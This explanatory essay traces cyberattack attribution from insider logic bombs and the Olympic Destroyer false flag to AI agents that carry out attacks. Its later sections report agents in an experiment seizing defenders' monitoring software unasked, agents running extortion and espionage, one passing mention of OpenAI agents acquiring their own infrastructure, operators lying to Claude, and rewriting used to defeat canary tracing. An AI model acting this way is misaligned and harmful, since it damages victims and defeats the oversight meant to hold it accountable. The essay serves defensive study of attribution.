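At 9.30 a.m. on Monday 4 March 2002, hidden code began deleting the files on more than 1,000 computers at UBS PaineWebber, an American brokerage. Roger Duronio, a systems administrator, had resigned ten days earlier. He was angry because he had expected a bonus of $50,000 and received $32,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2006). The company spent more than $3 million assessing and repairing the damage.

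Prosecutors said Duronio built the bomb between November 2001 and February 2002, mostly while connected to the company's network from home. Some of the records they needed were therefore about four months old when the bomb went off. It also wiped the computers it was on, so Keith Jones, the government's forensic expert, worked mainly from backup tapes.

*Smoke 'em Out* (Belani and Jones, 2007) describes the logs that connected Duronio's house to the servers. Verizon, his internet provider, had recorded when he was online, his IP address, and his home address and telephone number. UBS's log of remote connections contained the same IP address and his username. The server also recorded who logged in, from where and for how long. A fourth log recorded each time a user switched to root, the account with full control of the system, which anyone planting the destructive code would have needed. In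 one example, someone using Duronio's username logged in to the central server at 3.08 p.m. and, apparently on the same day, switched to another account at 3.09.

UBS's administrators all used the same root password, and the company's logs did not show which of them was giving commands as root. Investigators had to infer this from who had logged in just before. A Secret Service agent testified that the connections from Duronio's home matched the dates and times at which someone planted or changed the code.

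### The page on the dresser

Fourteen agents searched Duronio's house for four hours, according to a trial report carried by Information Security News. They found a folded printout of the bomb's trigger code on the dresser in the main bedroom. Gaudin (2006) reported in *Forensics Expert Attempts To Link UBS Attack And Defendant* that Jones later found the same code on two of Duronio's home computers and testified that the printout matched it exactly.

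The printout contained source code, the readable form in which programmers write. UBS's servers ran a compiled version, which people cannot easily read. Someone who had only come across the bomb at work would more likely have had the compiled version. The name at the top of the printout also matched the original name of the source code for the program on the central server.

Investigators also found two short fragments of the malicious code on the workstation of another administrator, Charles Richards. But Richards had helped restore the system after the attack, which could explain the fragments. Duronio had left before the attack, so that explanation did not apply to him.

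### A bet against the company

Duronio had also bought put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. Gaudin (2006) reports in *Prosecutors* that Duronio bought 330 of them in the month before the attack, almost all on UBS. They were the only put options he ever bought, and he cashed in a retirement account that he shared with his wife to help pay for them. He bought 187 of them, more than half, on the last business day before the bomb went off.

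Duronio's options on UBS were due to expire on 15 March, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing “Logic Bomb”* (2002). The trigger was set for Monday mornings from March to May, so the logic bomb would go off twice before the options expired. One broker testified that Duronio insisted on betting $20,000 that the stock would plummet within a few days. The share price held steady, and he lost everything he had put in.

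The timing of Duronio's trades suggests that he expected something to happen in early March, not just that he was angry enough to bet against his company. But someone who knew about another person's bomb could have made the same trades, so prosecutors still needed the logs and the source code to show that Duronio had planted the bomb.

### The defence that someone else used the account

Duronio's lawyer, Chris Adams, argued that someone had posed as his client. According to Network Computing's *Defense* (2006), he said in his closing speech that one password opened the remote connection, the central server and the other systems. If so, the logs from those systems support one another less than they appear to, because an impostor who had stolen that password could have passed every check. At different times, Adams suggested that the culprit was Richards or outside hackers, or that a Cisco security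 test had gone wrong.

Kevin Faulkner, an expert for the defence, added that a root user can edit many of the logs. He also objected that the backup tapes were incomplete. They held 6.5 gigabytes from a central server with a capacity of up to 30, although nobody knew how full it had been, according to Bank Systems & Technology's *Defense Witness In UBS Trial Says Not Enough Evidence To Make Case*. Jones replied that he had recovered most of the data for the servers he examined, and that more data would not have changed his findings.

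Faulkner was right that an administrator could have altered UBS's own records. But nobody at UBS could edit Verizon's, which is why the home IP address mattered so much. Adams answered that an impostor had faked the address. The experts interviewed in *Spoofing Defense Dissed By Security Experts* (Gaudin, 2006) thought this practically impossible. When someone fakes an IP address, any reply goes to the real address, as it would if they wrote someone else's return address on a postcard. To plant code, the impostor would have needed a long two-way exchange with the server, and would have had to guess a number from about four billion possibilities to keep it going.

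An intruder could have avoided this problem by taking over one of Duronio's home computers and working through it. The connection would then really have come from his house, and the intruder could also have left the source code on that computer, but this would not explain the page in the bedroom.

Adams accused the government of planting evidence. He asked how agents who had never seen the bomb's code could have picked out one page from the many pages of code in the house. The agent in charge said he knew that the attack had happened at 9.30 on a Monday, and he knew a short name used in the malicious code. All of these details were on the page. That seems a good answer. Adams also complained that nobody had tested whether the page came from a home printer or who had scribbled on it, and the prosecution admitted that it had no fingerprints.

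Prosecutors told the jury that the defence's theories contradicted one another, since the hackers, Richards and Cisco could not all be guilty. This is a weak reply, because one believable alternative is enough for reasonable doubt. However, none of the alternatives explained all the evidence against Duronio. Richards might have known the password and the printout might have been planted, but Richards did not buy the options, and Duronio had dealt with the brokers himself.

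### The verdict and the missing disks

On 19 July 2006 the jury convicted Duronio of securities fraud and computer fraud, and acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the recommended range, and ordered him to pay UBS $3.1 million.

Duronio appealed partly because UBS and its contractor had destroyed a former colleague's hard drives, which might have contained evidence about the man he blamed. McKee (2009) upheld the conviction for an American appeal court in *United States of America v. Roger Duronio*. The trial judge had found that the company acted independently of the government, which had no ready access to the drives, and that Duronio had not proved bad faith. Duronio had also wanted the jury told that it could hold it against the prosecution that the colleague did not testify. The court refused because either side could have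 called him.

The decision does not bind later courts, but it illustrates a risk for innocent operators of agents. If a company deletes logs that might have implicated someone else, the operator may lose their best defence evidence and still have to stand trial.

### A trigger with Davis Lu's name in it

Duronio's trigger was a date that anyone could have chosen, but Davis Lu, a software developer at the manufacturer Eaton, used a condition that applied only to him. His code checked whether his account was still active in the company's Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts, and locked out every user if it was not. He named the code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

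Eaton had reduced Lu's responsibilities in 2018. On 9 September 2019 it placed him on leave and told him to hand in his laptop. The lockout began automatically and affected thousands of users worldwide.

Few people had a reason to make Eaton's network depend on Lu's continued employment, so the condition made him the obvious suspect. The condition was also still readable, because a trigger has to stay on the system until it goes off, whereas logs may expire during a long delay. An operator who told an agent to act if the operator's own account was closed would leave a similar clue while the agent waited.

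The name alone would not be enough for a conviction, because a colleague could have chosen it to frame Lu. Software also sometimes fails by accident when a company disables the account it runs under, but an accident is hard to believe when the code checks for one employee and then shuts out everyone else.

The company had other evidence because it was already investigating different sabotage, code that had been crashing its servers since early August. Belanger (2025), in *Developer gets 4 years for activating network “kill switch”*, reports that investigators traced the crashes to a computer using Lu's user ID, and then to a server that only he had access to. The rest of the malicious code was on that server. This is better evidence than UBS had from its root account, because UBS's administrators shared the password, whereas someone framing Lu would have had to get into his server as well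 as use his ID.

### What Lu searched for and deleted

Lu's search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges on a system, hide running programs and delete files quickly. Together, these searches resemble what happened at Eaton closely enough to support the claim that he planned it, although a developer might have an innocent reason for any one of them. Prosecutors argued that he wanted to stop his colleagues from repairing the damage.

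On the day Eaton told him to return the laptop, Lu deleted encrypted data from it and ran a command that kept forensic software from recovering the data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. According to the indictment, summarised in the department's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, he also tried to delete two projects and some system folders.

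Nobody can now say what the encrypted data contained, so its deletion doesn't prove that Lu wrote the code. People also clear private files from a work laptop before returning it, but few would take the trouble to make them unrecoverable, and the timing is suspicious. The deletion also helps link the account to a person. Lu had the laptop and Eaton had just told him to surrender it, so he very probably deleted the data himself.

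A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. He asked for a new trial, saying some of the evidence had taken him by surprise. Prosecutors answered that they had disclosed it properly and used the disputed part only to rebut false testimony he gave. The judge denied the request in July and sentenced him to four years in prison in August.

### Packages set for 2027 and 2028

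UBS and Eaton could begin with a short list of people who had access to their systems, but no such list exists when a stranger publishes code for anyone to download. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine packages that the security company Socket found on NuGet, a public library of ready-made code for programmers who use Microsoft's .NET tools. Someone had published them in 2023 and 2024 under the alias shanhai666, and people had downloaded them 9,488 times.

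Most of the code in the packages worked as advertised, and the same publisher had also uploaded three harmless packages. In the database packages, a few lines check the date. One trigger is set for 8 August 2027 and others for 29 November 2028. After the trigger date, each query has about a one-in-five chance of shutting down the whole program. Another package, aimed at industrial control systems, starts causing failures as soon as someone uses it.

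Pandya thinks the long wait makes attribution nearly impossible, mainly because the developers who installed the packages will have changed jobs by the time the triggers go off. Those job changes may make it hard for a victim to find out how the code got in, which is a separate problem from finding out who wrote it. If a company's records identify the developer who added the package, that person is probably another victim who trusted useful software.

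He also expects the random shutdowns to pass for ordinary faults, which they might in a rarely used program. But by his own estimate, an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash within about three seconds, and every company with the same package would start having trouble on the same date. Investigators would probably find the cause quickly but still not know who was behind it.

| Case | Evidence leading to an account | Evidence leading from the account to a person |
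|---|---|---|
| Duronio | Remote-connection, login and root-switch logs | Verizon's records, source code and printout at his home, options trades |
| Lu | User ID on the computer causing the crashes | Server only he could use, the trigger's condition, searches, deletions on his laptop |
| NuGet packages | The publisher's alias | None made public |

The alias ties the nine packages to one account, but people can open an account on a public package library under any name. The packages list different author names, which Pandya interprets as an attempt to make them look unrelated. They also contain a forged signature and comments in Chinese. The comments may indicate that the writer knew Chinese, but a vast number of people do, and anyone can copy a comment.

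The trigger dates are no more helpful. Lu's condition concerned one employee, and Duronio's date fell just before his options expired, but nobody has publicly connected 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028 to a person who stands to gain. An investigator could watch for unusual trades or extortion demands as those dates approach, though the publisher may plan neither and may not know which companies installed the code.

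Socket found the packages long before the database triggers were due, which gives investigators a chance to act early that UBS and Eaton never had. NuGet has since removed the packages, according to SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages*, but copies already built into other software remain. NuGet may have records of how the publisher signed up and where the uploads came from. The uploads were already about one to three years old when Socket reported them, so investigators would do much better to ask for those records now than after the first crashes in August 2027.

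## Olympic Destroyer: false evidence in a state cyberattack

Attackers can copy evidence that is more technical than the Chinese comments in the NuGet packages. In February 2018 someone attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware that contained a false flag, which is evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's.

The attack came on 9 February, the day of the opening ceremony. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Olympic website offline, so visitors could not print their tickets. It also disabled the ski lifts at a nearby resort, according to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords from one computer, used them to reach others, and wiped files.

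### Clues to several countries

Security companies got copies of the malware the same day from VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* reports that various companies blamed Russia, North Korea, Iran or China, mostly after analysing only a few of these samples.

Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, reviewed the main clues later that month. Intezer Labs, an Israeli company, had found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, APT3. But APT3 had built that tool from Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Intezer had also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10, and Talos had no innocent explanation for that match.

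Other clues pointed to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. Olympic Destroyer checked for a file with almost the same name as one Lazarus had used when robbing a bank in Bangladesh, and it wiped large files in the same unusual way as Lazarus. Researchers had already published both details, so an impostor could have copied them.

Olympic Destroyer also resembled NotPetya, destructive malware that had spread from Ukraine in June 2017. It moved between computers by some of the same methods and contained unused fragments of a public attack program related to one in NotPetya. Talos thought the fragments were probably a trap for analysts, though they might have been left over from an abandoned feature. Microsoft's security team announced that Olympic Destroyer used a related attack, then retracted the claim a couple of days later.

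Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) came out five days after the attack and named no attacker. The company suspected that someone had mixed code from several sources to confuse researchers.

### The header that matched too well

Kaspersky then found a match that looked much stronger. Most programs built with Microsoft's standard tools contain a Rich header, a hidden block that lists the tools used and how many components each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file wiper was identical to one in Lazarus malware and matched no other file known to Kaspersky. Microsoft has never documented the header, so few people would think of forging it.

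Some Kaspersky researchers still had doubts. Kim Jong-un's sister attended the opening ceremony, which made a North Korean attack on it hard to understand. Lazarus also protected its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer's was "123".

The researchers therefore compared the Lazarus header with the program it was supposed to describe, and found that someone had copied the header into the finished file. Securelist published the results in a separate article. The header listed components made with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming tools. But the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces and referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 tools, its header was completely different.

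The researchers also found a version of the wiper with a genuine header. Its timestamp was from shortly after the attack on the resort hotels began, and it shut computers down without the first version's one-hour delay. Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. The timestamp could be false, but someone in France uploaded the file to VirusTotal that afternoon, so it can't have been made much later.

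This is unusually good proof of a forgery, because anyone with the file can repeat the test without trusting Kaspersky. It removes the best evidence against North Korea, but it does not identify anyone else or completely clear North Korea. Lazarus could have forged its own header, hoping that researchers would notice the forgery and look elsewhere. Kaspersky thought this unlikely, since an attacker cannot predict how carefully researchers will check.

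### A server in Argentina

One of the hotels gave Kaspersky access to an infected server and a log of its network connections. The server had been communicating with a machine in Argentina, which someone had bought from a Bulgarian reseller on 10 October 2017, four months before the attack. The reseller still had the buyer's name, Simon, and an email address, but the buyer had connected through NordVPN, a service that hides its customers' locations and accepts bitcoin. Kaspersky also linked the server to a web domain with Swedish registration details, and from there to a small network in Kazakhstan, but could trace it no further.

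The attackers had mostly worked outside Korean office hours, perhaps because they lived in another time zone or wanted to avoid attention. Kaspersky noted that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used the same kinds of services before, but could not rule out that someone was framing Sofacy as well.

### What a forgery costs

Investigators call technical traces like these "indicators". They also consider working methods and motive. The table roughly ranks these kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

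| Evidence | What faking it takes | In the Olympic case |
|---|---|---|
| Code similarity | Copying a public sample | The Lazarus header, file name and wiping method |
| Working methods | Following published descriptions throughout the attack | The password "123" did not fit Lazarus |
| Credentials | Stealing a password, or much more work to fake a long account history | The attackers used passwords stolen from an IT supplier |
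| Infrastructure | Controlling a server already linked to someone else | A rented server hid the buyer but did not frame anyone |
| Motive | Choosing a victim that someone else would want to harm | North Korea had little apparent reason to attack |

The ranking has exceptions. Similar code is strong evidence if outsiders have never had access to it. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Duqu, spying software that shared important components with Stuxnet. Few people could have had that code, so researchers were reasonably certain that both programs had the same authors. By contrast, Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language settings easy to fake.

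Evidence that is hard to fake can still be weak. A forger would have to choose a different victim to fake a motive, but several countries may have had a real reason to disrupt the Games, so motive may do little to identify the attacker.

### How, what, who and why

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels. On the technical level, investigators work out how the attack happened. On the operational level, they combine the technical findings with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have done it. On the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because code rarely reveals a motive.

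Investigators also move back and forth between the levels. Kaspersky's researchers had a strategic doubt, since a North Korean attack made no political sense. That was part of the reason they checked the Rich header, which led to their technical discovery.

Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources available to investigators the "aperture". A wider aperture helps most at the strategic level. When spies broke into American government computers in the late 1990s, investigators supplemented the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. With these additional sources, which security companies seldom have, they attributed the intrusions to Russia with reasonable certainty.

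The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. It lists five things to examine: tradecraft (the attacker's habits), infrastructure, malware, intent, and reports from outside sources. It ranks tradecraft as the most important because habits are harder to change than tools, but notes that tradecraft loses value as evidence once it is public and others can imitate it. This is compatible with ranking working methods as easy to fake, because a group may struggle to hide its own habits even when a stranger can copy the published ones.

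### Six named officers

On 15 October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers from Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security researchers call the unit Sandworm. The British government publicly accused Russia on 19 October, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) attributes specific tasks to individuals. It alleges that Petr Pliskin and Yuriy Andrienko wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that Artem Ochichenko created email accounts through infrastructure the group also used in the malware attack. It also alleges that Anatoliy Kovalev drafted a deceptive email on 28 November 2017, and that the group sent a slightly different version to 29 Olympic addresses later that day. According to the indictment, members of the group studied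 Lazarus malware in the months before the attack to imitate it. Shortly after releasing Olympic Destroyer, they logged in to a server in Moscow and looked for news of the damage.

Nobody could have learned these things from the malware. A program may contain clues to how someone built it, but it doesn't show who drafted an email or what the group read afterwards. Even the victims had only the version of the email that the group sent.

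The charges do not explain how investigators learned of these acts. In *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice thanks Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter, several foreign governments and Britain's intelligence services. The group used Gmail addresses, so Google's account records are a plausible source for some of the details, as is secret intelligence.

The individual names also strengthen the case against the GRU. Rid and Buchanan observe that investigators may have to identify a person before they can identify an organisation. In one case, a researcher linked a hacker's online name to a man whose photographs placed him at a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

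The alleged motive was revenge for Russia's punishment over doping. On 5 December 2017 the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee, and by about 19 December the group had begun breaking into the Games' IT suppliers. But prosecutors dated the first preparations for the deceptive emails to early November, before the suspension, and the server in Argentina was bought even earlier. The long dispute over doping therefore explains the attack better than the suspension alone.

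The investigators needed records from about seven weeks before the damage to document the break-ins, and older records to document the preparations. According to the indictment, malware that Unit 74455 used against Ukraine's finance ministry in 2016 let the unit delay the destruction, with one setting for its date and time and another for a delay in minutes.

### Accusing, sanctioning and convicting

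A security company sets its own standard of proof for a report. It can also decline to name anyone, as Recorded Future did, and still help customers block the malware.

Governments likewise decide for themselves when they are sure enough to accuse another state publicly. They may need more evidence to get others to act on the accusation. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* notes that naming a rival state might not be enough to build a legal case or convince partners.

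Sanctions generally require more evidence than an accusation but less than a conviction. In the United States, officials can freeze someone's assets without a trial. If that person sues, the court asks whether the officials had adequate evidence for their decision, and it may consider classified material that the person never sees.

An American grand jury can indict someone on just probable cause, which means a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. It usually hears only the prosecution's side. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, after the defence has had a chance to challenge the evidence. The Department of Justice noted that the charges against the six officers were "merely accusations". All six lived in Russia, so a trial was unlikely.

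The charge also affects what prosecutors must prove. As Eichensehr (2020) notes, the American offence of economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government. The officers faced charges such as damaging computers and wire fraud, which do not require proof that the Russian government ordered the attack. A jury could therefore convict Pliskin without deciding Russia's role. The rules on state responsibility that the sea mine cases illustrate would determine whether Russia was legally responsible.

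Some courts accept much less evidence when attribution is a side issue. Eichensehr describes American judges who were deciding whether people whose data had leaked faced enough risk to sue. The judges assumed that the unidentified hackers were criminals planning fraud.

### Is attribution solved?

Some researchers think capable states have largely solved attribution. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. Rid and Buchanan add that a single mistake is enough for investigators to find an attacker. Lin claims only that attackers can't be fully confident of staying hidden.

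The Olympic case seems to support this view. Within weeks of the attack, unnamed American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military spies were responsible, and more than two years later the indictment accused the GRU. But both accusations came from the American government, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Agencies also have little reason to publicise their mistakes, so it is hard to know how often they fail or blame the wrong state, and there is no public error rate for them like the one for fingerprint examiners.

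Critics object that the public has to trust governments' accusations without being able to check them. ORF America, a think tank, considers missing evidence and low confidence valid grounds for criticising an accusation. Kaspersky dismissed the newspaper report as rumour because nobody could check it. Rid and Buchanan had raised a similar problem with a 2014 American indictment of five Chinese officers, which contained little of the evidence for their identities. A security company had published more about the same army unit 15 months before the indictment.

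The usual reply is that publishing evidence reveals how a government obtained it, and the target can then close off the source. This is a good reason to withhold an intercepted call, but not to withhold everything. Rid and Buchanan favour more openness, partly because outside experts can then improve the analysis. A U.S. Department of Justice affidavit on the hacking of Sony Pictures shows that governments can publish more. It has whole sections on the attackers' emails, malware and technical infrastructure.

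The two sides are partly talking about different things. An intelligence agency may know who carried out an attack and still be unable to prove it in public. It also matters how precisely the attacker must be identified. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) examines a 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government. The attack's indicators overlapped with those of Unit 74455, but investigators eventually attributed it to another GRU unit, 29155. Someone who blamed Unit 74455 would have named the right country and agency but the wrong unit.

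Even if capable states can trace most serious attacks, they will not investigate every harm this thoroughly. Rid and Buchanan expect governments to spend more when the damage is greater. The target of a blog post by someone's personal agent can't count on years of work by the FBI and foreign intelligence services.

### When an agent does the hacking

Agents make a hacking group's methods much easier to imitate. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, gave agents instructions based on public descriptions of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. All the attacking agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. They attacked two simulated networks defended by other agents, in 20 experiments of about six hours each. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and all ten on the military network failed.

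In the successful attacks, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used were in the official profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, and that this undermines attribution based on attackers' methods. Most of the lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents. The percentages alone are not enough to establish that analysts would be fooled, because different groups share many techniques and the same attack might fit several profiles about equally well. A better test would be to give experienced analysts the records of these attacks, along with records of real ones, and ask them to name the group.

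In eight of the experiment's ten successful attacks, the agents also took over the defenders' own monitoring software and used it to control the network. They had not copied this habit from anyone, and none of the instructions mentioned it. An analyst who saw the same trick under several disguises might suspect that one agent system was behind them. But many customers could use the same system, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) emphasises that identifying the tool is a separate question from identifying who directed it.

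Code similarity loses value for the same reason when a model writes the code. Forgeries may also become more consistent, because an agent could check every file before releasing it. Whoever made Olympic Destroyer was apparently in a rush and forgot to fake one header. Working hours are nearly useless as evidence if an agent runs day and night, and the language of the comments is weaker evidence when the model can write in dozens of languages.

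Credentials and infrastructure keep more of their value as evidence if the operator arranged them personally, because a company may have a record of the operator opening an account, renting a server or paying for a model. They are less useful if the agent finds its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Motive still helps investigators find the operator when the operator chose the victim, but it helps much less when the agent did. For example, a list of Hugging Face's enemies would not have led anyone to OpenAI.

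## Linking an attack to an account at the model provider

Many customers' agents run on the same model and behave similarly, so investigators have to match what the victim saw with the model provider's account records to find the customer behind an attack.

### What victims find

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an extortion attack that the security company Sysdig observed. The attacker took over one server and used it to reach a second, then encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of the attacker's code.

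Clark gives several reasons for thinking that an AI agent was doing the work. The code was full of comments explaining each step, including why a particular database was worth destroying. People rarely annotate commands they will use only once, but language models do it by default. After one failed login, the attacker worked out the cause and sent a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. The attacker also responded to planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

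The ransom note contained a Bitcoin address that appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation. A model may have copied it from its training data, but it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so the operator may own it. Clark could not tell which, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions. The wallet may be the best lead to a person if the operator owns it, but if the model copied the address, tracing the payments would lead investigators to someone unconnected to the attack.

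Other companies found similar traces in 2026. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked campaigns for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, summarises their findings from more than ten campaigns between July and September. In every campaign, the agents divided their commands with section headers and wrote overly detailed comments. In more than half of the campaigns, the agents' scripts also contained notes of their reasoning.

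The speed of the commands also helped investigators separate the agent's work from a person's. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was typing and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. In these campaigns, a person carried out the first break-in and set the goals, so the slow early commands may be the best place to look for that person's habits.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which agents shared information through Markdown text files. Google's investigators found Markdown instructions directing another agent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. That agent's traffic came from the victim's own network addresses, so the addresses did not lead to the attacker.

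These traces are good evidence that an agent acted, but they come mostly from the model or the software around it, and unrelated people may use the same model and software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intruders using ARTEX and similar ready-made agent software built for security testing.

Investigators might at least be able to use the traces to work out which provider to ask. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, points out that some models tend to use particular combinations of commands. Trent also thinks that attackers would need a lot of effort to remove the comments from a script. This seems doubtful, since ordinary software can delete comments without changing what the code does. A script without comments is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

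Often the public does not even know which model an attacker used. As of 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online catalogue of published reports, listed 289 attacks in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. The model was named in 119 of them (41%). The catalogue covers much more than agents. AI only assisted a person in 197 of the attacks, for example by imitating someone's voice, while it was partly autonomous in 67 and worked on its own in 25. The catalogue omits unreported attacks, and two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289.

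### An agent that exposed its operator

In one case, an agent's actions left investigators with far more information than a victim would normally have. Unit 42 found a Chinese-speaking hacker who sent instructions through Telegram to an agent running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Following one instruction, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the hacker's whole workspace to the internet, including configuration files, target lists, keys for AI services, and logs of the agent's work.

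The operator had taken other precautions, emptying directories of attack code after using them and setting Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to store less on their computer. That setting did not affect OpenAI's own safety records. OpenAI told Unit 42 that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign, after its safeguards repeatedly refused the account's requests.

Unit 42 identified two aliases and a city, Zhuhai, from the exposed files and the operator's GitHub activity, but it published no legal name. Investigators could learn more from the keys, because each one belongs to an account. However, the operator used DeepSeek's own hosted service for most of the agent's work, so DeepSeek, a Chinese company, probably holds the most useful log, and foreign investigators may have trouble getting it.

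### What Anthropic's logs could support

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes an attack from the provider's side. A group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated it over the next ten days.

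The requests had passed through Anthropic's servers, so the company was able to read them, connect them to accounts, ban those accounts and warn the organisations under attack. A victim working alone could not have done any of this. The operators had falsely told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. That is valuable evidence of intent, because someone with an honest purpose has little reason to invent a cover story.

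Anthropic went further and attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A provider's records can support part of that conclusion, since they may contain the operators' working hours, language, connection addresses and payment details, and a list of targets can suggest whose interests an attack served. But people can disguise most of these, and a log of requests does not normally reveal who employs the person typing. The public report included little of the evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from the logs and how much from other intelligence. The public evidence supports little more than the description by Chocron and colleagues, who refer to a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

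A single provider may also have only part of the record. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

### When the account belongs to someone else

Even a complete log may point to the wrong person if the attacker used stolen keys. In the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker stole the victim's cloud keys and used them to run AI models at the victim's expense. The provider would have recorded those requests under the victim's account. JADEPUFFER also searched for keys to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others, which an attacker could use in the same way.

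Intermediaries create a similar problem. Google reports that attackers get anonymous access to premium models through professional middleware (services that sit between the customer and the provider) and cycle through automatically registered accounts. The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests for Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy. The provider may then be able to identify only the proxy, and investigators have to ask its owner which customer sent the requests.

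### How a canary works

Suppose an agent is running a scam by text message and the police want to know whose it is. They have its messages, and some model provider probably has a matching log, but nobody knows which of the provider's many active sessions is the agent's. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the messages to the session with a canary, distinctive content that the agent will read and pass on to its model. Their protocol has four steps.

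1. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will read it. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply reply to it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave marked files or pages there.
2. The authority records when the agent read the canary. It can use the time of its own message, or a file that raises an alert when something opens it. It then allows a margin on either side for processing delays and inaccurate clocks.
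3. The authority sends the canary and the time window to each participating provider, which searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. Each provider ranks the sessions that match. It can investigate the accounts itself or return the candidates to the authority.

The method does not require the agent's operator to cooperate or register anything in advance, but it depends on an honest provider. Chocron and colleagues exclude providers that collude with an attacker.

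The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a support agent. When the operator did not interfere, the researchers recovered every code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier they had put into a web server's responses.

Ordinary software can lose a tracking identifier by accident. A voice agent may mishear it, and an agent that summarises a long conversation may leave it out, so its placement matters. In one test, the researchers put software between the web server and the agent to remove anything that looked like a tracking identifier. Identifiers in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time, compared with 24% for those in a page's hidden metadata.

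An operator who expects canaries can destroy exact strings by rewriting everything before the model receives it. Chocron and colleagues use properties of meaning or style to trace such operators, because these can survive rewriting. They might include the caller's emotional state, the topic and the way the caller talks in a conversation, or the purpose and layout of a web page.

None of these properties identifies a session by itself, since a provider may have thousands of angry customers at any moment. The authority therefore draws a secret combination of properties at random from a long list. In the conversation tests, the list had 30 properties, which allow 142,506 combinations of five. The authority writes messages with all five properties, and a classifier at the provider looks for sessions that contain at least three. The operator may know the whole list, but not which five the authority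 drew.

### How often it works

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent attacking specially built websites. They planted five properties each time. To declare a match, the provider had to find three of them in the conversations and four in the other two settings.

| | Conversations | Web pages | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions detected | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
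| Detected after general rephrasing | 83.1% | 96.2% | 92.9% |
| Detected after informed rewriting | 19.2% | 93.9% | 71.4% |
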